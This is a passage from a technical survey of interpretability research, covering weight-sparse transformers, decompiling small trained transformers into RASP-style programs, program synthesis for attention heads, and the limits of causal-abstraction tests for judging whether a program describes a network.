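Zhang and colleagues distinguish their aim of recovering an abstract program from the faithful translation that Friedman and colleagues wanted. Each step can introduce small differences between the program and the trained model. A head may follow its pattern at most positions but not all, PySR may find a formula that is only close, and the researchers discard small weights and round coefficients. They report very low errors, but only for the kinds of input they tested.

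This approach can hide the faults an audit should find. A reader can trace the missing label in the audited counting program because the extracted code contains that fault. A formula fitted to ordinary examples would probably have described plain counting, which matches the program on nearly every input but not on seven equal tokens. Similarly, if a recovered program scores 98%, a reader can't tell from the score whether the network made the mistakes or the extraction introduced them.

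A formula is still the better description for a reader who wants the general idea. It is less suitable as ground truth for scoring other interpretability methods, unless someone has compared it with the network on every relevant input and under interventions.

### Language models with very few connections

Gao and colleagues trained a fairly standard transformer, similar to GPT-2, to predict Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They tightened this limit gradually over the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also kept about a quarter of the activations nonzero at various points in the network.

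The limit applies to connections and does not specify where any variable is stored, so training determines the algorithm and encoding. But a neuron with only a few connections can read from and write to only a few dimensions of the residual stream. This makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons, as superposition would require.

To find circuits, the researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the network must choose between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels (single dimensions that a layer reads, writes or uses for attention) that still performed well when every other part was frozen at its average value. At the same task performance, circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

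In one task, the network has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron in an early MLP responds to either kind of quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, so the network outputs the matching mark.

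Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, which is the same calculation as `frac_prevs` with a bracket in place of the letter "x". A later head treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. If this explanation is right, the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one, because the average falls as the list gets longer. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 in ten tokens but only 0.05 in 40, which is less than the 0.1 that one bracket gives in ten.

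The complete model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability, which did not have the constraint. This shared weakness is better evidence of a realistic algorithm than any Transformer Program has provided. The explanation is incomplete, though, because it leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that the researchers considered secondary, and those parts have 1,217 connections. The researchers also studied only three circuits in this detail, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

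### The price of sparsity

Making more of a model's weights zero, while keeping the total number of weights fixed, gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed gives smaller circuits and better predictions, because the same number of connections can be arranged in more ways. Gao and colleagues could not keep circuits this simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed this as a challenge in November 2026.

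Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, so zeros scattered through a matrix do little to reduce computing time. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to match the efficiency of dense ones or the ability of the most capable systems. Leo Gao writes in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that the team accepted the drawback of having to train a special model because the circuits are so clean.

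To explain existing models, the team trained a sparse model together with "bridges" to a dense one. A bridge before every attention and MLP layer translates the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's, and back. Each bridge is trained to predict one model's activations from the other's. Training also runs inputs through part of one model, across a bridge and through the rest of the other, with the output trained to match the original dense model's. This resembles an interchange intervention, except that the replacement value comes from another network.

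In one test, the researchers gave the models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's quotation-mark channel to its value for a single mark and used the bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The results come from two examples in four-layer models, and the researchers call them preliminary. The researchers suggest that a bridge could one day cover a narrow kind of behaviour in a larger model, such as deception, with less effort than explaining the whole model.

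### Do the circuits describe the whole model?

A circuit that works by itself may not work the same way inside the full network. Gao and colleagues found that removing the circuit badly damaged the network's performance, so the circuit matters. But they acknowledge their circuits fail a stricter test, causal scrubbing, which replaces supposedly irrelevant values with values from other inputs instead of with averages. The search also rescales the pruned model's outputs to improve its score, and the researchers are unsure whether this is justified in general.

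Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, reproduced the main results and presented evidence that the circuits differ from what the complete models compute. This criticism concerns the pruning more than the sparse training. The nonzero weights describe the network exactly, but there are too many to read, and a few weights chosen for one task are only a hypothesis about how the network performs it. Explaining weights one at a time on all the training data might avoid this problem. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, presented at a 2026 conference, tests this approach with explanations generated by a language model.

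### Sparse activations as a cheaper alternative

Other researchers limit how many features are active at once instead of how many connections exist. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters in which every MLP receives its input through a small number of active features. The network computes each feature's fixed direction from its index number instead of storing a huge dictionary. They estimate that training takes 8 to 14 times as much compute as for a dense model of similar ability. The features did at least as well as those from sparse autoencoders on several interpretability tests, but the MLPs and attention heads that use them are still dense.

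Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small transformer on children's stories for testing interpretability methods. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, of which only the eight most active can affect the output. A language model wrote a description of each of 100 neurons and used it to predict when the neuron would be active. These predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model that predicted text equally well.

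The researchers then tested whether two methods could recover the known output directions of these neurons. Sparse autoencoders, which are trained only on an MLP's output, found directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.47 to the true ones. Transcoders, which learn to predict the output from the input, reached 0.71. This test compares the methods directly on natural language, which compiled programs don't allow. But the transcoder had the same structure as the MLP, with the same number of units and the same limit of eight active at once, so its advantage may be smaller on an ordinary dense model.

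## Recovering programs from transformers trained without constraints

The designs so far make networks readable by changing how researchers build or train them. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) tested whether such changes are necessary. They trained small transformers similar to GPT-2 in the ordinary way, rewrote each one as a RASP program, and then removed as much of the program as they could. Networks that also worked on inputs longer than any in training usually contained a short program, while those that failed usually did not.

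### From weights to an equivalent program

The method uses a dialect called Decompiled RASP, or D-RASP. Its two starting variables, `token` and `pos`, have a dimension for each possible token or position, with a 1 in the dimension that applies. The residual stream at the start of the network is then

E·token + P·pos

where the columns of E and P are the vectors that the network has learned for each token and position. To score a pair of positions, an attention head multiplies a query from one by a key from the other. Each has a token part and a position part, so the score splits into four terms. The term that compares tokens is

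token(i)ᵀ (EᵀQᵀKE) token(s)

where Q and K are the head's query and key matrices, and the head at position i is scoring position s. The product in brackets is a table with a row and a column for each token. A reader can look up, for example, how strongly a "b" attends to an earlier "a".

Each of the four tables becomes a `select` operation. The rest follows the original RASP, except that `aggregate` uses softmax weights, which allows graded attention, and a new `project` operation turns variables into scores for the possible next tokens.

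Multiplying the matrices together also removes the arbitrary choice of coordinates. Rotating the residual stream changes E, Q and K, but the rotations cancel in EᵀQᵀKE, so the variables don't have to line up with the axes. The variables don't need separate dimensions either. One network copied lists drawn from 150 different tokens with a 64-dimensional residual stream, so its token vectors must have overlapped. The method still recovered a short program from it.

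Layer normalisation is a bigger obstacle because it divides the stream by a number that depends on everything in the stream, so the score no longer splits into separate terms. The method replaces this division with a fixed scaling. If the replacement does not change the network's behaviour, the D-RASP program is exactly equivalent to the network. In practice, Huang and colleagues accept a small change, and they do not extract programs from networks that stop working properly after the replacement.

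An equivalent program can still be far too long to read. Every route through the network gets its own variable, and every head needs a `select` operation for each pair of variables it could compare. A network with one layer of four heads becomes a 56-line program, and one with four such layers becomes a program of 16,201,616 lines.

### Cutting the program down

Huang and colleagues never write out the longest programs in full. They first remove whole connections between components, then individual routes, and finally comparisons between pairs of variables. Each candidate for removal has a gate that training can open or close. A closed gate replaces the signal with a constant, which carries no information about the input. Training adjusts the gates and the constants to minimise

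difference from the original outputs + λ × number of connections kept

A larger λ gives a shorter program that follows the network less closely. The researchers tried many values of λ and kept the shortest program with a match accuracy of at least 90%. Match accuracy is the share of inputs on which the program and the network give the same answer at every scored position, so a single differing token makes the whole answer a mismatch.

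They then try to replace the remaining tables and MLPs with standard operations, such as "attend to the previous position" or "keep only the largest entry". This worked for 34% of `select` operations, 30% of `project` operations and 19% of MLPs. A person has to interpret the rest from pictures of the tables or from examples of what an MLP does.

The two programs for finding the most frequent letter in a string, of 56 lines and 16 million lines, both shrank to the same three lines. The shortened program averages all the tokens so far to get each letter's fraction of the input, and uses these fractions as the scores for the answer. This computes `frac_prevs` for every letter at once, so ordinary training also produces at least one algorithm that people have compiled with Tracr.

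A high match accuracy shows that the remaining routes are enough to reproduce the network's answers. Because training chooses the constants that best make up for the removed routes, accuracy can be high even if the original network uses those routes. The method also usually splits an MLP with several inputs into new, separately trained MLPs with one input each, which only imitate the original.

### A recovered sorting program

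One network with a single attention head learned to sort lists of different numbers. It reads a list and a separator, and then writes the sorted list one number at a time, followed by an end marker. Its recovered program has five lines:

1. `select` scores every earlier token against the current one. The highest scores go to numbers slightly larger than the current number.
2. `aggregate` averages the tokens with these weights.
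3. An elementwise operation, taken from the MLP, keeps the number with the largest share.
4. `project` uses the result as the scores for the next token.
5. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

The table shows what happens after the network has read 10, 15, 4, 9 and the separator.

| Latest token | What the head mostly attends to | Next token |
|---|---|---|
| separator | 4, the smallest number | 4 |
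| 4 | 9 | 9 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 15 | 15 |
| 15 | nothing in particular | end marker |

No number in the list is larger than 15, so the head spreads its attention widely in the last row, which causes the MLP to end the list.

Unlike `sort_unique`, the trained network never needs to count, because its input includes the last number it wrote and it only has to find the next larger one. The Tracr model has to fill every position at once, so some of the difference comes from the form of the task.

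The pruned sorting program matched the network on 95% of input lists. Simplifying its table to make it easier to read lowered this to 90%.

### Which networks contained a short program

Huang and colleagues trained networks on 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages (sets of strings defined by a rule). For a formal language, the network had to list the symbols that could come next. The networks had one, two or four layers and trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens. For each task, the researchers picked the network that did best on inputs of up to 150 tokens and tried to decompile it.

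| Tasks | Generalised to longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalise | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The eight successful algorithmic tasks involved finding the most common token, sorting, counting from one number to another, and several kinds of copying. The unsuccessful tasks were parity, binary addition, and copying strings with many repeats. Shaw and colleagues had also found that ordinary transformers fail on longer parity inputs.

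The pattern fits the conjecture that transformers generalise to longer inputs when a short RASP program can solve the task. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls a framework based on C-RASP, the counting variant of RASP, the most predictive account of length generalisation so far. For two restricted versions of C-RASP, it proves that the training sample needed to guarantee generalisation grows exponentially with the size of the smallest program for the task. The decompiled networks are more direct evidence that training finds such programs, because the theoretical results concern which programs exist.

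Three of the nine programs recovered for formal languages use no attention, which makes those successes less impressive. One is a constant, because its language consists of strings of 1s and the same symbols are allowed at every step. In the other two, the current symbol determines what may come next. A more interesting program checks brackets nested up to four deep by averaging the symbols seen so far. It allows the string to end only when opening and closing brackets are equally common.

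The failures are also hard to interpret. The method worked on brackets with maximum depths of 2, 4 and 12 but not 3, although all four networks generalised and the task hardly changes between depths. In all five networks that generalised but could not be decompiled, fixing the scaling in layer normalisation changed the answers too much. These networks might use a simple algorithm that D-RASP cannot express in a few lines.

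Networks that fail on long inputs may be hard to decompile only because the program must also reproduce their erratic mistakes on those inputs. To test this, Huang and colleagues took six networks that were nearly perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens but failed on much longer ones, and tried to match them only on the shorter inputs. This produced programs for three of the networks, but match accuracy stayed close to zero for the other three. A network can therefore do a task almost perfectly without containing any short program that this method can find.

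### Random seeds and further training

Choosing the best network for each task makes generalisation and short programs look more closely linked than they are. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks from different random seeds for each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks. They decompiled 56 of the 80 networks, and 56 generalised, but the two groups were not identical. All ten networks generalised when copying lists in which no pair of neighbouring tokens occurs twice, but the method failed to decompile three of them. On a task that combines three majority votes, none of the ten generalised, yet the method decompiled two.

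Different networks often yielded the same program. The ten networks that find the most frequent letter had seven different sets of connections after pruning, but all ten yielded the same program. Recovering a program therefore has an advantage over listing the components of a circuit, because two networks can run the same program in different heads.

The program can also change during training. At one point, a network that copied lists without repeated pairs found the right place by matching two tokens separately and adding the scores. After further training, its MLP first combined three neighbouring tokens into a single variable. Accuracy was almost the same at both points, so testing the network's answers would not have revealed the change.

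### Decompiling Tracr models with a neural network

Another way to recover programs is to train a neural network to translate weights back into code, using a compiler to generate as many pairs of programs and weights as needed. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines, compiled them with Tracr, and trained a transformer on the results. The decompiler receives each weight matrix as a list of numbers, labeled with the matrix's type and location.

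The decompiler was tested on 1,000 new programs in two ways. In one, it saw the correct code up to each point and predicted only the next piece. In the other, it wrote the whole program by itself.

| Result | Given the correct code so far | Writing alone |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the original program | 30% | 26% |
| Gives the same outputs as the original | 41% | 73% |
| Runs without errors | 60% | 91% |

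The test in which the decompiler writes the program alone is more realistic. The decompiler does better on two of the three measures in this test, probably because RASP often allows several versions of the same program, and the decompiler can continue the version it has started. However, matching outputs are only weak evidence that it recovered the algorithm. In a sample of 10,000 random programs, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program, but only about 5% were exact duplicates.

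A decompiler that works on these compiled weights may not work on trained networks. *Decompiling Tracr Transformers*, a blog post about the project, describes clear lines and triangles in the compiled matrices, whereas trained ones look almost random. A decompiler can learn to recognise these shapes without learning anything that applies to other weights. For example, a row of weights that reads only the first of two dimensions is (1, 0). Rotating the whole model by 45 degrees turns the row into (0.71, 0.71). The network still computes the same function, but the decompiler was not trained on matrices like that. Huang and colleagues' method avoids this problem because the rotations cancel.

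Compression causes the same difficulty because it mixes the variables and changes the matrix sizes. Thurnherr and Riesen did not test their decompiler on compressed or trained networks. They suggest adapting it to compressed Tracr models as a step towards trained ones, because gradient descent produces part of a compressed model's weights. However, compressed models still use the human-written algorithm, so a decompiler could succeed on them and fail on networks that solve their tasks in ways absent from its training data.

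Scale is another problem. The decompiler has about 1,000 times as many parameters as the networks it translates. Thurnherr and Riesen also found that a person can still need several minutes to work out what one of the short programs does.

### Replacing attention heads in language models

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, worked with real language models but had a narrower goal: to find short Python programs that each reproduce the attention pattern of a single head. They showed Claude Sonnet 4 examples of where a head attends, asked it to write a function that predicts the pattern from the text, and let it revise the function once. Writing programs for all 1,664 heads in four models cost about $150.

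They scored each program by adding up the smaller of the real and predicted weights for every pair of tokens, and dividing by the sum of the larger ones. If a head gives two tokens weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and the program predicts 0.6 and 0.4, the score is (0.6 + 0.2)/(0.8 + 0.4), or about 67%. For each head, they then chose the best program from the whole collection, usually one written for a different head. The average scores in the paper's main text are 69% for GPT-2 small, 74% for TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, and 79% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, but an appendix gives 61% for GPT-2 small and 67% for TinyLlama.

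To test whether the programs could stand in for the models' attention patterns, Hayes and colleagues replaced the patterns with the programs' predictions, starting with the heads that had the best scores. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, on simple children's stories like those used to write the programs. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average across the three models. Programs of the wrong kind raised it by more than 1,000% when only 5% to 10% of heads were replaced.

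But many of the heads may not matter much. A large share of the programs mainly attend to the first token, a common way for a head to do almost nothing. Hayes and colleagues therefore compared replacing heads with programs to switching the same heads off. The programs did better in GPT-2 and Llama at every level of replacement tested, but in TinyLlama they had no advantage until about a quarter of the heads were replaced or switched off.

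The results on six question-answering benchmarks are less convincing. The models kept their scores with 30% to 40% of heads replaced, but GPT-2 did about equally well with up to half of its heads switched off, and TinyLlama with up to a third. Each benchmark also had only 200 questions, so a difference of a few percentage points could easily be due to chance.

A program that predicts well where a head attends can also leave out most of what the head does. It does not describe what information the head copies from those positions, and it does not explain the model's MLPs. The programs work directly from the text and may call ordinary software to analyse grammar. A program that uses such software to find the subject of a sentence could match a head well, but it would not explain how the earlier layers identify the subject. In D-RASP, by contrast, every comparison comes from the network's own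 weights.

### Between small networks and language models

The largest networks that Huang and colleagues decompiled have roughly 3 million parameters, and each performs one task. For such networks, a short program fairly describes what ordinary training produces when the task involves counting, sorting or copying and the network also succeeds on longer inputs. The decompiled networks copy lists that have no repeated items using the same two-step lookup that Friedman and colleagues' Transformer Program learned, so the constraints on that network did not force an artificial solution.

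Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model is equivalent to a simple program, because its training data is so varied. A model might still contain short programs for particular tasks. Real language models contain induction heads, which perform the lookup used for copying. But Huang and colleagues have not yet applied the method to any language model, and it depends on the way GPT-2 represents positions, which most newer models have abandoned.

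Researchers might not have to decompile a large model directly if they could show that it solves a task the same way as a small one. Sun and Toneva developed a test for this that doesn't require knowing the algorithm. They make copies of each model, altering parts that don't matter for the task, and check whether the model's internal activations resemble those of its copies more than those of the other model. The score is close to 1 if the two models are indistinguishable by this comparison and close to 0 if they are easy to distinguish. It averaged 0.01 between their RASP-based networks that sort and those that count.

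They then applied the test to GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters, on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. The average was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but only 0.13 between them. A program recovered from a small Pythia model might therefore also describe how a large one does this task, but probably not how GPT-2 does it. Even the smallest of these models is more than 20 times the size of any that Huang and colleagues decompiled.

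## When a known program remains the true description of a model

Training can change how a network reaches an answer without changing the answer. Researchers who compress a compiled model, or train a new network to implement its circuit, therefore need evidence that the original program still describes the resulting network. Several tests can provide some of this evidence, but more than one program may still describe a network that passes them all.

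### Five tests and what they miss

The table lists the tests roughly from weakest to strongest. A "swap" is an interchange intervention, which replaces a value with the one it takes on another input.

| Test | What a pass rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Same outputs | Wrong answers on the tested inputs | Any other method that gives the same answers |
| Same outputs after swapping each program variable | A method that doesn't depend on the variable as the program does | Help from parts outside the circuit |
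| No effect from swapping parts outside the circuit | Information about the input arriving through those parts | Constant contributions, and backups that matter only when several parts change together |
| Same stored values at each layer | A new encoding | Routes that bypass a stored value |
| Agreement on inputs outside the training distribution | A method that works only on familiar inputs | Inputs that nobody has tried |

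The order is only rough because a network can pass a later test and fail an earlier one. For example, a sorting network could store every target position exactly as the compiled model does, but compute its output from the original tokens instead. It would pass the comparison of stored values but fail the swap test.

Testing unfamiliar inputs also differs from the other tests because researchers can repeat any of the first four on new inputs. For small tasks, they can remove the remaining doubt by trying every permitted input, as Lee and colleagues did for their repaired counting programs. That check still does not cover longer inputs.

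### Swapping target positions in a sorting model

One example of the swap test uses `sort_unique`, which moves each token to its `target_pos` (the number of smaller tokens). With 3, 1, 2 as the base input and 1, 3, 2 as the source input, the test keeps the base tokens but gives them the target positions from the source.

| Token in the base input | Its own target position | Target position from the source |
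|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |

A model that uses the variable should now output 3, 2, 1. A model that ignores it will still output 1, 2, 3.

If all the test inputs are orderings of 1, 2 and 3, a network can ignore the variable without losing accuracy. It could answer 1, 2, 3 every time, or move each number to the position one below its value. Both methods give perfect outputs but fail the swap. Both would also fail on the list 5, 1, 3, so a wider range of inputs would expose them too.

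Testers need many pairs of inputs, including some that change every token's target position. In this pair, the token 2 has the same target position in both lists, so the swap doesn't show whether the model uses the variable for the middle of the list. A model could place the first and last tokens by their target positions and put the remaining token in the gap.

### The same variable in a new code

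A model can pass the swap test without storing `target_pos` in the compiler's encoding. Suppose a model stores positions 0, 1 and 2 as the numbers 10, 20 and 30, all in the third of the compiler's three dimensions, and its later layers can read this encoding. The base tokens 3, 1, 2 then carry 30, 10, 20. After the swap they carry 10, 30, 20, so token 3 moves to position 0, token 1 to position 2, and token 2 to position 1. The output is 3, 2, 1, as the program requires.

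Comparing stored values would make this model look badly wrong. The compiler's codes for the three positions are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while the new codes are (0, 0, 10), (0, 0, 20) and (0, 0, 30). The cosine similarity is 0 for the first two positions and 1 for the third, an average of 1/3.

This follows from a general rule in the theory of causal abstraction, which defines when a simple program correctly describes a more complex system under interventions. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that if a program describes a network in this sense, it still describes the network after someone re-expresses the network's variables one-to-one. The average similarity of about 0.8 that Lindner and colleagues found in their compressed sorting model therefore doesn't refute the program.

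It doesn't confirm the program either, because the model might combine the re-encoded number, w, with the 1/(1 + w) left by the first attention layer. Suppose that it chooses the token for position 1 by the earlier score, −w − 4/(1 + w), and uses the lowest and highest w for positions 0 and 2. It sorts correctly. But if the tester swaps only w, the scores for position 1 combine new and old values:

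| Token | New w | Old 1/(1 + w) | Score for position 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1/3 | −1.33 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | −6 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | −3 |

Token 3 fills position 1 as well as position 0, and the output is 3, 3, 1. If the tester swaps both quantities, the output is 3, 2, 1 again. So whether the model passes depends on which stored values the tester counts as the target position.

### Several programs for one network

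Even when every swap succeeds, another program may explain the results equally well. For example, a program could count larger tokens instead of smaller ones and subtract the count from 2. For the list 3, 1, 2, the larger-token counts are 0, 2, 1, which give the same target positions, 2, 0, 1. In any list of three different numbers, each count determines the other, so swapping `target_pos` can't distinguish the two programs.

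A researcher could tell the two programs apart by looking at which tokens the first head compares, or by trying a list with a repeat, such as 2, 2, 1. The program that counts smaller tokens sends both 2s to position 1, and the one that counts larger tokens sends them to position 2. Neither result would count as an error, because `sort_unique` isn't meant for lists with repeats.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how common such ambiguity is. They trained networks small enough to list the possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. In it they found 85 circuits that gave the right answers when run without the rest of the network. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent ways to label its neurons as logic gates.

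They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that responded to swaps exactly as the algorithms' variables did. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, with 159 matches in total. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match with an algorithm. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

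The circuit counts overstate the ambiguity for a network built from a known program. Méloux and colleagues accepted any circuit that worked alone, even if the parts they had removed affected the answer in the complete network. The search for matching algorithms used a harder test, but it also didn't require the rest of the network to have no effect. Gupta and colleagues designed their strictness loss to impose this requirement, so it should rule out some rival explanations, although nobody has repeated the XOR count with it.

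Studies of pretrained language models also suggest that the same behavior can have several explanations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits with different structures but the same function in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons and found alternative circuits more often when the model's confidence in its answer was low. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits did not function alike.

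### A map that does the work itself

To test whether a program describes an ordinary network, researchers usually have to find where the network stores each of the program's variables. They train a map that converts the network's activations into new coordinates, one or more of which should stand for the variable. They then swap those coordinates, convert back, and check whether the output changes as the program predicts.

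Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this test is uninformative if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, because any algorithm for a task then fits any network that solves it. The proof's main assumptions, which are fairly weak, are that different inputs always produce different activations and that, for each answer, every layer has some activation that produces it. A powerful enough map can itself identify the input from the activations, calculate the variable, and choose new activations that give the required answer.

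Their experiments showed that training can find such maps. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm's single variable recorded whether the two names appeared in the order A, B, A, B or A, B, B, A. When the maps were nonlinear, Pythia models with random weights matched the algorithm on 100% of swaps, although they couldn't do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps approached a perfect score only after full training.

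The nonlinear maps did much worse on new names, scoring poorly when the training and test sentences had none in common. Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalisation should be part of the test.

### Restricting the maps

An obvious reply is to allow only linear maps, or only rotations. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept that whether a network implements a program depends on which maps one allows. In their view, even an unrestricted map gives a legitimate, minimal sense of implementation, but not necessarily a good explanation.

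They illustrate this with a system that checks two pairs of objects and reports whether both pairs match or both differ. In the natural program, one variable records whether the first pair matches, another records whether the second does, and a final step compares them. Their system instead computes the final answer directly from all four objects. It also records whether the first pair matches, but never uses that record. A one-to-one map can still recover the natural program's variables, since the final answer and the first comparison together determine the second. Many people would deny that this system follows the natural program, even though it passes the formal test.

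Linear maps can mislead in a similar way. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for a variable in Llama 3.1 8B that records whether to carry a 1 in two-digit addition. They did not find one using rotations alone, but they did using a rotation followed by a linear map on just two dimensions. Swapping the variable's value between sums had the predicted effect. For example, 27 + 64 requires a carry and 18 + 11 does not, so replacing the carry value in the first sum with the value from the second should change the answer from 91 to 81.

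A simplified network shows how this can happen when no later layer reads the variable. Let the variable, d, be 1 when the sum needs a carry and −1 when it doesn't. Another direction, s, is normally 0, but a large positive s adds 10 to the answer and a large negative s subtracts 10. Suppose the map's new coordinates are d and s − d, which are 1 and −1 for 27 + 64. Replacing the first coordinate with −1 and keeping the second gives s = −1 + (−1) = −2, which lowers the answer by 10. The swap succeeds because the map has connected two unrelated directions.

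Removing the two dimensions from Llama lowered its accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs left it at about 99.1%. This is strong evidence that the model didn't need the supposed carry variable, though Sutter and colleagues note that language models can sometimes compensate for missing parts. They also prove that rotations can create the same illusion under stricter conditions.

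Constructed models avoid much of this problem because researchers don't have to search for a map. Tracr specifies the dimensions of each variable, and SIIT assigns each variable to a component before training begins. The problem returns when compression changes an encoding and researchers have to find the variable again. They should then keep the map simple, test it on inputs not used to fit it, and check that removing the variable worsens the model's performance.

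### Asking only for useful explanations

One can also drop the assumption that only one explanation is correct. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control the network. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations use different terms but give the same predictions.

Geiger and colleagues also connect good explanations with prediction, especially for inputs outside the original test. If a child can compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces, the natural program suggests that the child can also compare pairs of arrows. A convoluted map fitted to the original examples gives no reason to expect this.

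Preferring the simplest explanation does not always narrow the candidates to one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which a symmetry of the network swaps two equally small explanations. The paper also points out that a realist, who believes that the network runs one particular algorithm, still needs evidence that singles that algorithm out.

The pragmatic position is reasonable for someone who wants to control a network, but the builders of a benchmark must still decide which of several useful answers should get credit.

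### When two explanations are equivalent

Sun and Toneva propose a definition of equivalence that could help with that decision. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To allow for approximate equivalence, they measure the distance from each network that implements either interpretation to the nearest network that implements the other, and use the largest such distance.

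For lists without repeated numbers, counting smaller tokens is equivalent to counting larger ones if the only variable is `target_pos` and one-to-one re-encodings are allowed. The two are no longer equivalent if the description also includes which tokens the first head compares. Sun and Toneva therefore define equivalence relative to a chosen level of detail, and they show that a definition without one gives absurd results.

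Nobody can list every network that implements a program, so the test uses a sample of altered copies of the two models. The score is near 1 if a model's activations are closer to its own copy's than to the other model's about half the time, and 0 if they are always closer.

To calibrate the test, they used SIIT to train 100 networks for each of their six sorting and counting programs. Networks for the same program scored high, as they should. The four sorting programs averaged 0.43 with one another, compared with 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. The score can therefore reflect partial similarity, such as between sorting upwards and downwards.

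The test can give the wrong result for compressed models because it measures how well a linear map can convert each model's activations into the other's. A linear map can turn a one-hot position into a number, but with three or more positions it can't turn the number back into a one-hot code. A sorting model with `target_pos` re-encoded as a number could therefore look like a different program even if it passed every swap.

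Sun and Toneva also prove that similar activations guarantee similar interpretations only if each interpretation tightly limits how a network can carry it out. The interpretation "produces the sorted list" sets almost no limit, since it fits every network that sorts correctly.

### What each use requires

A method that searches for circuits needs labels for the components and connections that take part. How the network encodes its variables doesn't matter, so testers should swap components inside and outside the circuit and don't need to compare stored values. They should also swap groups of outside components together to find hidden copies of a variable. If two heads could each supply `target_pos`, a method that finds either one has found a working circuit.

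To test a method that searches for features, researchers also need to know the correct directions, which SIIT doesn't specify. Gupta and colleagues suggest training networks to place variables in chosen subspaces instead of whole heads, which would specify some of these directions. Compressed Tracr models have known directions, provided that researchers check for changes in encoding. But the ones that Bereska and colleagues measured never had more effective features than dimensions, so they would not test whether a method can separate features in superposition.

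Compressing a learned Transformer Program could combine known variables with an algorithm found by training, but no published work appears to have tried it. In the closest experiment, Korznikov and colleagues took an 8,192-neuron MLP layer from their sparse transformer and trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate it. After 50,000 steps, the dense layer's normalised squared error was about 8%. The original neurons provide a list of features to look for in the dense layer, but training compared only the two layers' outputs, so the match doesn't show where, or whether, the dense layer represents each feature.

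A full decompiler has to return the whole program, so its score depends on the code as well as the circuit. Transformer Programs help here because Friedman and colleagues extract code that matches the hard model exactly. Still, a decompiler may return different code that is equally correct. A fair score would compare outputs on every permitted input where possible, swap corresponding variables, and allow one-to-one changes of encoding. For `sort_unique`, a decompiler that returns a program counting larger tokens should then get full marks on lists without repeats. To include lists with repeats, the benchmark's builders would have to specify the correct behaviour in advance.
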